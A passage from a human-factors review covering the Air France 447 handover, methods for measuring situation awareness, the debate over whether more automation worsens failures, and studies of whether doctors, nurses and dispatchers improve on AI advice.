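| 2:12:02 | The engines are near idle and the aircraft is still stalled. | Both copilots say they have no valid displays. |
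| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

A human operator is a much weaker backup when the fault that disables the automation also removes information the operator needs to take over. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected because its airspeed data had become unreliable, and the pilots then needed the same data to fly by hand. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection.

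The handover also came without an explanation. The computers had detected a sudden fall in several measured speeds, but the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust. The monitoring pilot read these messages aloud but found nothing in them to indicate which procedure to use. According to the BEA, the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed information.

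At first, the pilot needed to make only moderate corrections, mostly to keep the wings level, because in alternate law the computers still kept the aircraft close to level. Instead he made large movements in both directions and kept raising the nose. The BEA attributes the first sharp pull to surprise, emotional shock and a lack of practice at high altitude. It could not establish why he continued, but suggests, among other explanations, that he may have been concentrating on the roll or acting on his earlier wish to climb above the cloud.

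#### Which mechanisms fit?

Complacency explains little of what happened after the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. An alarm sounded, the pilots responded at once, and they noticed the speed problem within about eleven seconds. Their awareness failed at the second level, understanding, and never recovered.

Missing cues are a better explanation. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull back harder as the speed falls towards a stall, so they can feel the danger through the controls. On the A330 in alternate law, the pilot doesn't have to pull harder, and the BEA thinks this may have helped to hide the stall. The monitoring pilot also lacked a cue, because each pilot has a separate sidestick and it is hard for one to see how the other is moving theirs, especially at night.

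There are also signs of mode confusion. The flying pilot may not have understood what alternate law meant, and may have held on to a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was reasonable in normal law. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering, may also have caused confusion. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and later came back on their own in a different mode. They had been guiding the aircraft to hold its altitude, but just before the long stall warning they were guiding it to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the bars, which would have made the stall warning seem wrong.

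Unlike the copilots, the captain had missed the 97 seconds or so in which the problem developed. He walked into a cockpit full of alarms, with the aircraft near its earlier altitude but falling fast. He would have had to question the copilots to understand what was happening, and there was no time. The copilots did not understand it either, even though they had been there throughout.

#### Training and displays

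All three pilots had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator in the previous year or so. The exercise was set shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots said that it produced no fault messages, whereas there were many on the night of the accident. The copilots had never practised either the procedure or flying by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises had been at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger, and they had known to expect the stall warning.

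The displays made diagnosis harder. The stall warning was only a sound, and another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. No instrument showed the angle at which the wing met the air, which determines whether it stalls. The warning also went silent when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the angle data as invalid. Later in the descent, lowering the nose, which was the correct action, brought the data back and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

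The BEA found in seventeen similar events that pilots rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. But in the airspeed failures known before the accident, the aircraft had stayed close to its flight path. Misunderstanding the failure was therefore common but usually survivable. It was fatal on flight 447 because the sustained climb used up the aircraft's speed before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

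The accident is strong evidence that a qualified crew can fail to cope with a sudden, unexplained handover, but weaker evidence that hours of monitoring had dulled their awareness. Better training, a clear message about the speeds or a more consistent stall warning might each have changed the outcome, and investigators could not measure how much each factor contributed.

### Can awareness be measured?

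The BEA had to infer what the crew understood from their words and actions, and its analysis often uses the words "possible" and "probably". Such inferences can be circular. If the only evidence that a crew lost awareness is their fatal mistake, the loss of awareness cannot also explain that mistake. Researchers therefore try to measure awareness separately from performance, but they disagree about how.

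#### Stopping the task to ask

In the experiment with the coloured boxes, Endsley and Kaber used Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation and asks questions with known answers. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; this Endsley is Tristan, not Mica) gives examples of such questions. The 31 participants ran a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes, with twelve interruptions. At each one, the screen went blank and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A perception question might ask whether a fuel pump is on. A comprehension question might ask whether the level in a tank is rising, which depends on several pumps. A projection question might ask whether the tank will fall below its limit within 30 seconds.

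Pausing a simulation to question operators tests their knowledge rather than their confidence, but the interruptions disrupt the work, and the method can't be used in a real emergency. The results also depend on which questions the researcher asks. A pilot who doesn't remember a number but knows exactly where to find it could score badly despite being ready to act.

Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid the interruptions by estimating awareness from physical signals. Participants wore sensors that recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical response. The researchers built models to predict the question scores from these signals and tested them on data not used to build them. Q², their measure of success, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average. The models scored 0.36 for total awareness, 0.26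 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. The crew of flight 447 lacked comprehension, so a monitor of this kind might have missed the problem.

#### Asking people to rate themselves

It is easier to ask people afterwards how aware they were. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this with ten ratings in three groups: how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person could supply, and how well they understood. The score is

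awareness = understanding + supply − demand.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared supervising a self-driving car with supervising a drone. Eighteen people watched simulations of one vehicle at a time while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Sometimes they had only camera views. At other times they wore a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, with the screens on or off.

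With cameras alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, which could also meet hazards from above and below. In the component ratings, higher demand lowered the drone's score by about 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while greater attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people rating the task as harder, which lowers the score even for someone who understands the task perfectly.

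The vest raised the overall scores, even when the screens were off. For the drone, people with only the vest averaged 21.5, against 16.0 for people with only the cameras. Those with the vest may well have known more about the hazards, because it pointed to each one directly. But ratings of understanding rose significantly only when people had both the vest and the screens. All the study's outcome measures were self-ratings, so they cannot show whether people with the vest were better informed or only felt that way.

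Wang and colleagues themselves cite evidence for caution about SART. In a comparison of the two methods, SAGAT measured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. Confidence is a particularly poor substitute for knowledge in research on automation, because a complacent operator may feel fully informed. In another study, of licensed control-room operators, SART's demand and supply ratings grouped with mental workload, and understanding formed a separate factor. SART can still show how hard a job feels, and its understanding ratings are more informative alone than as part of a total.

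#### What the measurements have in common

The choice of method affects any attempt to combine the research. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis, pools 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Of the seven influences on awareness that it examined, the type of task had the strongest association, so findings about coloured boxes may not apply to cockpits or dispatch rooms. The association between awareness and performance was positive but only moderate, so an operator may pass an awareness test and still take over badly, as some of Endsley and Kaber's students did.

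## Does more automation make its failures worse?

Poor awareness matters most when the automation fails and a person has to take over. The psychologist Christopher Wickens argues that the more the automation was doing, the worse the takeover goes. He calls this the lumberjack effect, comparing automation to a tree: "the higher it stands, the harder it falls" (*The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, a 2021 lecture for NASA).

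Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. If the lumberjack effect is real, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster and more accurate than surgeons with a simpler one while the system works, but do worse when it fails or makes an error. A full test of this trade-off has to measure performance both in routine use and after a failure. Even if the effect is real, the routine gains may outweigh the losses after failures.

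### Eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The individual results conflicted, and most of the experiments were too small to answer the question alone.

Degrees of automation have no unit, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked manual work 0, the least automated system 1, and so on. They also ranked the systems by outcome, giving two systems different ranks only if the experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares manual work, software that sorts alarms, and software that also recommends a response. Tau is +1 if performance improves significantly at each step and −1 if it gets significantly worse at each step.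 If no difference is significant, the experiment counts as 0. Finally, the researchers averaged tau across the experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed (return-to-manual performance) | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

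All four correlations were in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the one for workload was not statistically significant. Onnasch and colleagues also found no degree of automation below which the benefits in routine operation came without drawbacks. Most of the papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed recommend a moderate level of automation, and this finding counts against that advice.

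The correlations measure how consistently an outcome moved in one direction, not how far it moved. A tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse, and a delay of two seconds could count as much as a delay of two minutes. Small experiments can also distort the average, because one that misses a real effect is counted as a zero and given the same weight as a large experiment.

The results behind the average also varied a good deal. Return-to-manual performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, hardly changed in three and improved in one. Awareness fell in five of eleven, did not change in four and rose in two, one of which was Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the coloured boxes. Some of the awareness results were also indirect. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice from the machine as a sign of lost awareness, which can be circular,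 as in accident investigations.

### The boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues proposed that the harm from failures increases most when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. For example, software that flags the man with chest pain as high-risk leaves the dispatcher to decide what to send, while software that recommends a particular ambulance takes over part of that decision. They attributed the greater harm to people becoming passive when they no longer choose the response themselves.

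Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on both sides of this boundary. In those six, automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and at −0.90 with return-to-manual performance, which is close to the strongest possible negative correlation. If this holds generally, designers could automate analysis fairly freely and be careful only about automating decisions.

However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and the −0.90 is the average. Both experiments came from the same research group, and two of the meta-analysis's authors, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, co-wrote both. Onnasch and colleagues also identified the boundary after seeing the data, while checking several other factors that might have explained why the studies differed, such as the participants' experience and the number of tasks they had. The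 boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has very little evidence behind it, and a search of that kind can turn up a pattern by chance.

Two results suggest that carrying out an action, and not only deciding on it, keeps people engaged. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a test in which a computer located and identified a target, and the pilot either kept final control of releasing the weapon or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept final control responded faster on a monitoring task. Similarly, Endsley and Kaber's students recovered less well when the computer carried out the strategy for them. But the pilots' faster monitoring doesn't show how well they would have taken over from a broken system.

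### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. More automation improved routine performance in one of the other four experiments, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the remaining two. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers using an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft, and found no significant effect.

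*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), by University of Toronto engineer Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reports an experiment with licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. Eight crews used software that guided them through operating procedures. The software had one manual setting and three increasingly automated ones.

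Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario in a 2024 reply to their critics. Each crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. The software could not go on to its next step, and the crew was supposed to shut a separate block valve instead. Then a fault elsewhere, such as a leak or an electrical failure, triggered the relief system. The crew had to shut the block valve quickly, or the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which triggered the relief system again. Each crew faced four versions of this scenario, one at each setting, with a different stuck valve and fault each time.

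The setting made no significant difference to response time, task performance or workload. Awareness scores rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and the setting accounted for about 30% of the variation in them. But one result in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, did fit the effect. Operators reported more difficulty working with the software, and more out-of-the-loop problems, as it became more automated.

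The slides also cover an earlier experiment, in a simulator run by the French utility EDF. Participants completed routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, and the researchers found no loss of awareness, no added workload and no worse performance when the automation failed. That would match only the first half of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when it fails. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the software.

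### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study of professionals but argued that it was not a proper test, mainly because a valve had failed rather than the automation. The procedure software was there partly to help with such faults. Better software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but we would learn nothing from that about what happens when the software itself recommends the wrong step.

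Mica Endsley, who joined the dispute in 2024 mostly on Wickens's side, disagreed with him on this point and thought the stuck valve was typical of many real failures. Air France 447 supports her view, because its autopilot was not broken either but had lost reliable airspeed data. Skraaning and Jamieson call such cases systemic failures, as distinct from the simple loss of an automatic function. They cite a review of driving research by Kanaan and Donmez that found only two experiments using systemic failures. So the nuclear study tested a realistic and neglected kind of failure, but its result does not apply to software that gives bad advice.

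#### The awareness measure

After each scenario, operators rated how important plant measurements had been, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then scored whether each rating agreed with a judgement experts had made beforehand. Wickens and colleagues objected that knowing a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open. The ratings may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which operators would have at any automation setting. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario a crew might have worked out what had confused them earlier.

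Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall one isolated moment. They added that the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure, which recorded whether operators looked at the important displays. In two studies, that measure had correlated with scores from a stop-and-ask method like SAGAT. This gives the eye-tracking measure some support, but the questionnaire is a different instrument and needs its own validation. The rise in awareness is therefore the study's weakest finding, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that automation made the crews more aware.

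#### Too few crews?

With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so its non-significant result is not evidence that there is none. Endsley made the same criticism of other studies that seemed to contradict the lumberjack effect, including one with six participants and another with three at each level of automation. In the study of air traffic controllers, participants tended to perform worse with an unreliable aid than manually, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.14).

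In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) stood by their conclusions after adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and repeating the analysis. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, at 0.94, so the result is good evidence against a large effect. The analysis could still have missed a smaller effect, which might matter in a nuclear plant.

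Endsley also suspected that after the first stuck valve, crews were looking for the next one and were no longer surprised. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews continued to differ widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve. This makes it unlikely that every crew had simply learned the solution, but crews could still have expected a failure without knowing how to respond to it.

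#### The missing half

Wickens and colleagues rightly said the study was an incomplete test of a trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. It could test whether more automation made failures worse, but not whether it improved routine performance.

They also thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' own reports too easily. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain those reports, and that the lumberjack model doesn't predict how operators feel. The reports can't establish that performance would suffer, but experienced operators may notice a weakness that doesn't show up in four scenarios, so designers shouldn't ignore their reports.

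#### A law or a tendency?

Much of the disagreement is about how strong a claim the lumberjack effect is. Endsley says that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, but that the risk also depends on competing tasks, training and how clearly the display shows what the automation is doing. A few studies that found no such effect would not refute this claim. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the effect as a general prediction, and say that its supporters must either show that it holds in realistic settings or modify it.

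Endsley's version is more plausible but less useful for design. If the effect depends on so many conditions, a designer can't predict from the degree of automation alone whether a particular control room will have the problem.

Endsley also drew on a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and classed 58% of them as involving loss of awareness or being out of the loop. This shows that experienced crews have such problems outside the laboratory, but not that the problems get worse as automation increases. The list contains no comparable flights with less automation, and it leaves out all the failures that crews handled well.

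A more recent nuclear experiment supports fairly high automation but does not settle the dispute. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. Two of them, "consensual operation" and "high automation", had the best combined effectiveness. A combined score is a poor test of the lumberjack effect because a large gain in routine work can hide worse performance after the automation fails.

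### Partly automated cars

Driving research has much larger samples. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with partially automated driving, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and stays ready to take over.

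Overall, these drivers' mental workload did not change with automation. The standardised difference was 0.04, where 0.2 counts as small, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15. Watching the system seems to have taken about as much effort as driving.

The result depended somewhat on how researchers measured workload. Physical signals such as heart rate showed no difference. Drivers rated their workload slightly lower with automation, but the difference was not significant. In the five studies that gave drivers a second task both with and without automation, they rated automated driving as clearly less demanding (a difference of 0.58). Reaction-time tests suggested slightly higher workload with automation, but Vasta and Biondi are cautious about that finding because people may also react slowly when they have too little to do.

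Drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on, with a moderate difference of 0.51. They also did more things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, but that result came mainly from three simulator samples. In the seven samples from real roads, the difference was small and not significant.

Unchanged workload therefore doesn't guarantee that a supervisor is paying attention to the right things. A driver may be as busy as before but look at the road less, and could then be slower to notice a failure. The meta-analysis can't confirm that slower response, because Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that looked only at takeovers. It also compared manual driving with a single level of automation, so it can't show whether the effects grow as automation increases. It casts doubt on the workload part of the lumberjack effect but doesn't test the central claim about failures.

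### What can a designer take from this?

In simple laboratory tasks, people often cope worse with a failure when the machine was doing more of the work. This is enough evidence to reject the assumption that the degree of automation makes no difference to how well people cope, but not to predict how much worse a trained crew will do if a designer moves from one degree to the next. The proposed boundary between automating analysis and automating action rests on two experiments, which cannot support a general rule, and the nuclear study cannot show that crossing that boundary is safe.

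Real systems can also be hard to place on a scale. For a 1998 experiment, experts sorted six nuclear scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce that sorting from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done, they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula. They also cite an FAA working group, which found that several airlines had based rules for pilots on a simple ladder of automation levels and later dropped the ladder. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off in different combinations, which do not form a single ladder.

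The boundary is still useful for deciding what to test. An ambulance service choosing between software that ranks patients by risk and software that recommends an ambulance could try both with working dispatchers. It would need to measure performance on ordinary calls and during more than one kind of failure. In one trial, the software might recommend the wrong crew; in another, it might work correctly but receive an outdated vehicle position. The service should separately analyze the first failure each dispatcher encounters, because dispatchers will then expect another. If they recover equally well with both versions, the service has little reason to give up the recommendations just because they rank higher on a scale of automation. But good performance on ordinary calls is not enough evidence that the recommendations are safe if dispatchers recover much worse with them.

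## Does a person checking an AI's advice improve the decision?

A dispatcher who receives a recommendation with every call has to judge the software's advice even when the software is working normally. The usual reason for keeping a person in this role is that the person and the AI are expected to catch each other's mistakes. In experiments, people with AI advice usually do better than people without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

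### What complementarity requires

A person and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the AI helps the person. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with an AI. If the AI alone is right 85% of the time, letting the doctor decide makes the diagnoses less accurate than leaving them to the AI.

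A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone (complementarity) only if they make mistakes on different cases. Suppose an AI reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a radiologist reads 75 correctly. If the AI also got all of the radiologist's 75 right, choosing between their answers can't get more than 80 right. Always choosing the correct answer would get all 100 right if they never made a mistake on the same scan.

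The person must also be able to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The table shows two of them. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists judged videos of bowel growths with a real AI.

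| First answers | Knee scans: cases | Final answer right | Bowel videos: cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 958 | 947 | 6,637 | 6,464 |
| Only the doctor right | 223 | 202 | 1,494 | 954 |
| Only the AI right | 284 | 46 | 1,078 | 827 |
| Both wrong | 83 | 1 | 1,371 | 245 |
| Total | 1,548 | 1,196 (77%) | 10,580 | 8,490 (80%) |

On the knee scans, the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. At least one of them was right in 95% of cases, so choosing well between their answers could have produced much higher accuracy than either achieved alone. But the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in just 46 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right, and their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's. The endoscopists were much better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. They started at 77% and their AI at 73%, and together they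 reached 80%.

Campagner and colleagues use this kind of table to derive a condition for when a doctor and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the doctor and that the doctor never changes an answer on which both agree. Each correct override then gives the pair one more right answer than the AI alone, and each incorrect override gives it one fewer, so the pair does better only if more than half of the overrides are correct. The radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times (46%).

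A person checking an AI's advice improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI improves. If software classifies 98 of 100 calls correctly and a dispatcher overrides it on five of them, at least three of the overrides will be wrong. Even if the other two correct both of the software's errors, accuracy will fall to 97%.

### What happens on average?

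Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

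| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

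People did better with AI advice than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, and these made up 336 of the 370 results. The combination did better in creation tasks, such as writing text, but these made up only 34 results, and the gain over the better of the two alone was not statistically significant.

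The effect of combining people with AI depended most on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, the same kind of participants used the same interface with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's score alone. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that this is because people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

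The seven clinical studies fit the same pattern. Doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone in the three studies where the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts instead point to doctors being too reluctant to follow a more accurate AI. In those four studies, the doctors kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

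#### Newer AI systems

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used older kinds of machine learning, and in some the researchers only pretended that an AI was giving the advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

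The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most studies of generative AI don't measure how the AI performs alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Removing outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's, because publication takes time. Better models would not necessarily increase complementarity, since they also raise the score that the combination has to beat.

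*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 percentage points above the doctors who used it. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, which recalls Bainbridge's "impossible task".

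#### Are averages the right measure?

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early version of the 2024 meta-analysis objects to its use of average performance. The referee argues that organisations keep people in high-stakes decisions because they fear rare errors, and that an average can hide the benefit of catching them. In the example of 100 calls, the dispatcher's overrides would lower accuracy but improve the service if the two correct ones saved patients in cardiac arrest and the three wrong ones only sent ambulances that nobody needed.

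In their published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human check may still be desirable where an AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. So the case for the human check depends on whether people catch the AI's worst errors.

### What happens when the advice is badly wrong?

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested this in a simulation of remote patient monitoring with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

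Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, so a loss of about 100% means that bad advice cancelled out that ability.

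Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its silence, despite contrary evidence. Unlike a complacent operator, someone with automation bias may look at all the evidence and still interpret it to fit the machine's answer. The nurses had the contrary evidence on the same screen. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses interpreted the patient's condition, not that the nurses were lazy or had consciously handed over the decision.

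In this study, the nurses and the AI met only one of the two requirements for complementarity. They had different strengths, and the nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm got wrong. But the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so they lost that advantage once they had seen the prediction.

These figures describe the AI at its best and its worst, not its average effect. A rough calculation using only those extremes (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%) suggests that the nurses would break even if the AI was at its best in about 64% of cases and at its worst in the rest. So a fairly accurate AI could improve the nurses' average performance while making them do worse in the cases where it is most wrong. This is evidence against the referee's hope that people will catch the rare errors, although most participants were students and no lives depended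 on their ratings.

#### Do experts resist bad advice?

Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The error rate was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work.

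An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The median reader found 39% of the cancers the AI failed to mark when working with it, compared with 71% when working without it. This study was also small and deliberately included many errors. It is still relevant to emergency calls, where a dispatcher might take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

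Teaching people about AI does not reliably solve the problem. Another trial that Sánchez reviews involved 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it. The problem may also not be specific to AI, since the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

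The nurses followed bad advice too readily, while the doctors in Campagner's four failures ignored good advice. This may be because those doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the nurses saw the prediction while they were forming an opinion. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. If it is right, asking for the person's answer first would protect against automation bias but make people more likely to ignore the AI when it is better than they are.

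### Do explanations help?

Having the AI explain its advice, a common proposal for helping people spot bad reasons, did not work for the nurses. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo says that the red bar showing the predicted risk "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had the same kinds of good and bad effects as predictions, but weaker.

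The meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. That gain is measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. Explanations that only persuaded people to follow the AI more often would produce the same gain whenever the AI performed better than they did. Sánchez similarly points out that explanations a program generates after reaching its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer, and can increase trust without making errors easier to see.

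It may be more useful to tell people how likely the AI is to be wrong in each case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but some AIs' confidence predicted their errors better than others'. The researchers measured this with a score that is 0.5 if confidence doesn't predict errors and 1 if the AI is always more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Each 0.1 increase in this score raised the advantage of the person and AI together over the better of the two alone by about two percentage points.

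However, the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing an AI's confidence. The two results are compatible if the confidence levels in many of the earlier experiments predicted errors poorly. Designers should therefore check confidence levels against actual errors before displaying them. The Nanning model's probabilities, for example, were noticeably less accurate than its ranking of patients.

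### Using AI to decide how much checking a case gets

AI can also decide where people should focus. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas in the images.

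| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

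The gain in sensitivity looks more impressive than the drop in interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening (6.4 compared with 5.0 without it), but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, and finding those early could still help the patient. Others might never have caused harm, which would make finding them overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't yet show how much women benefited.

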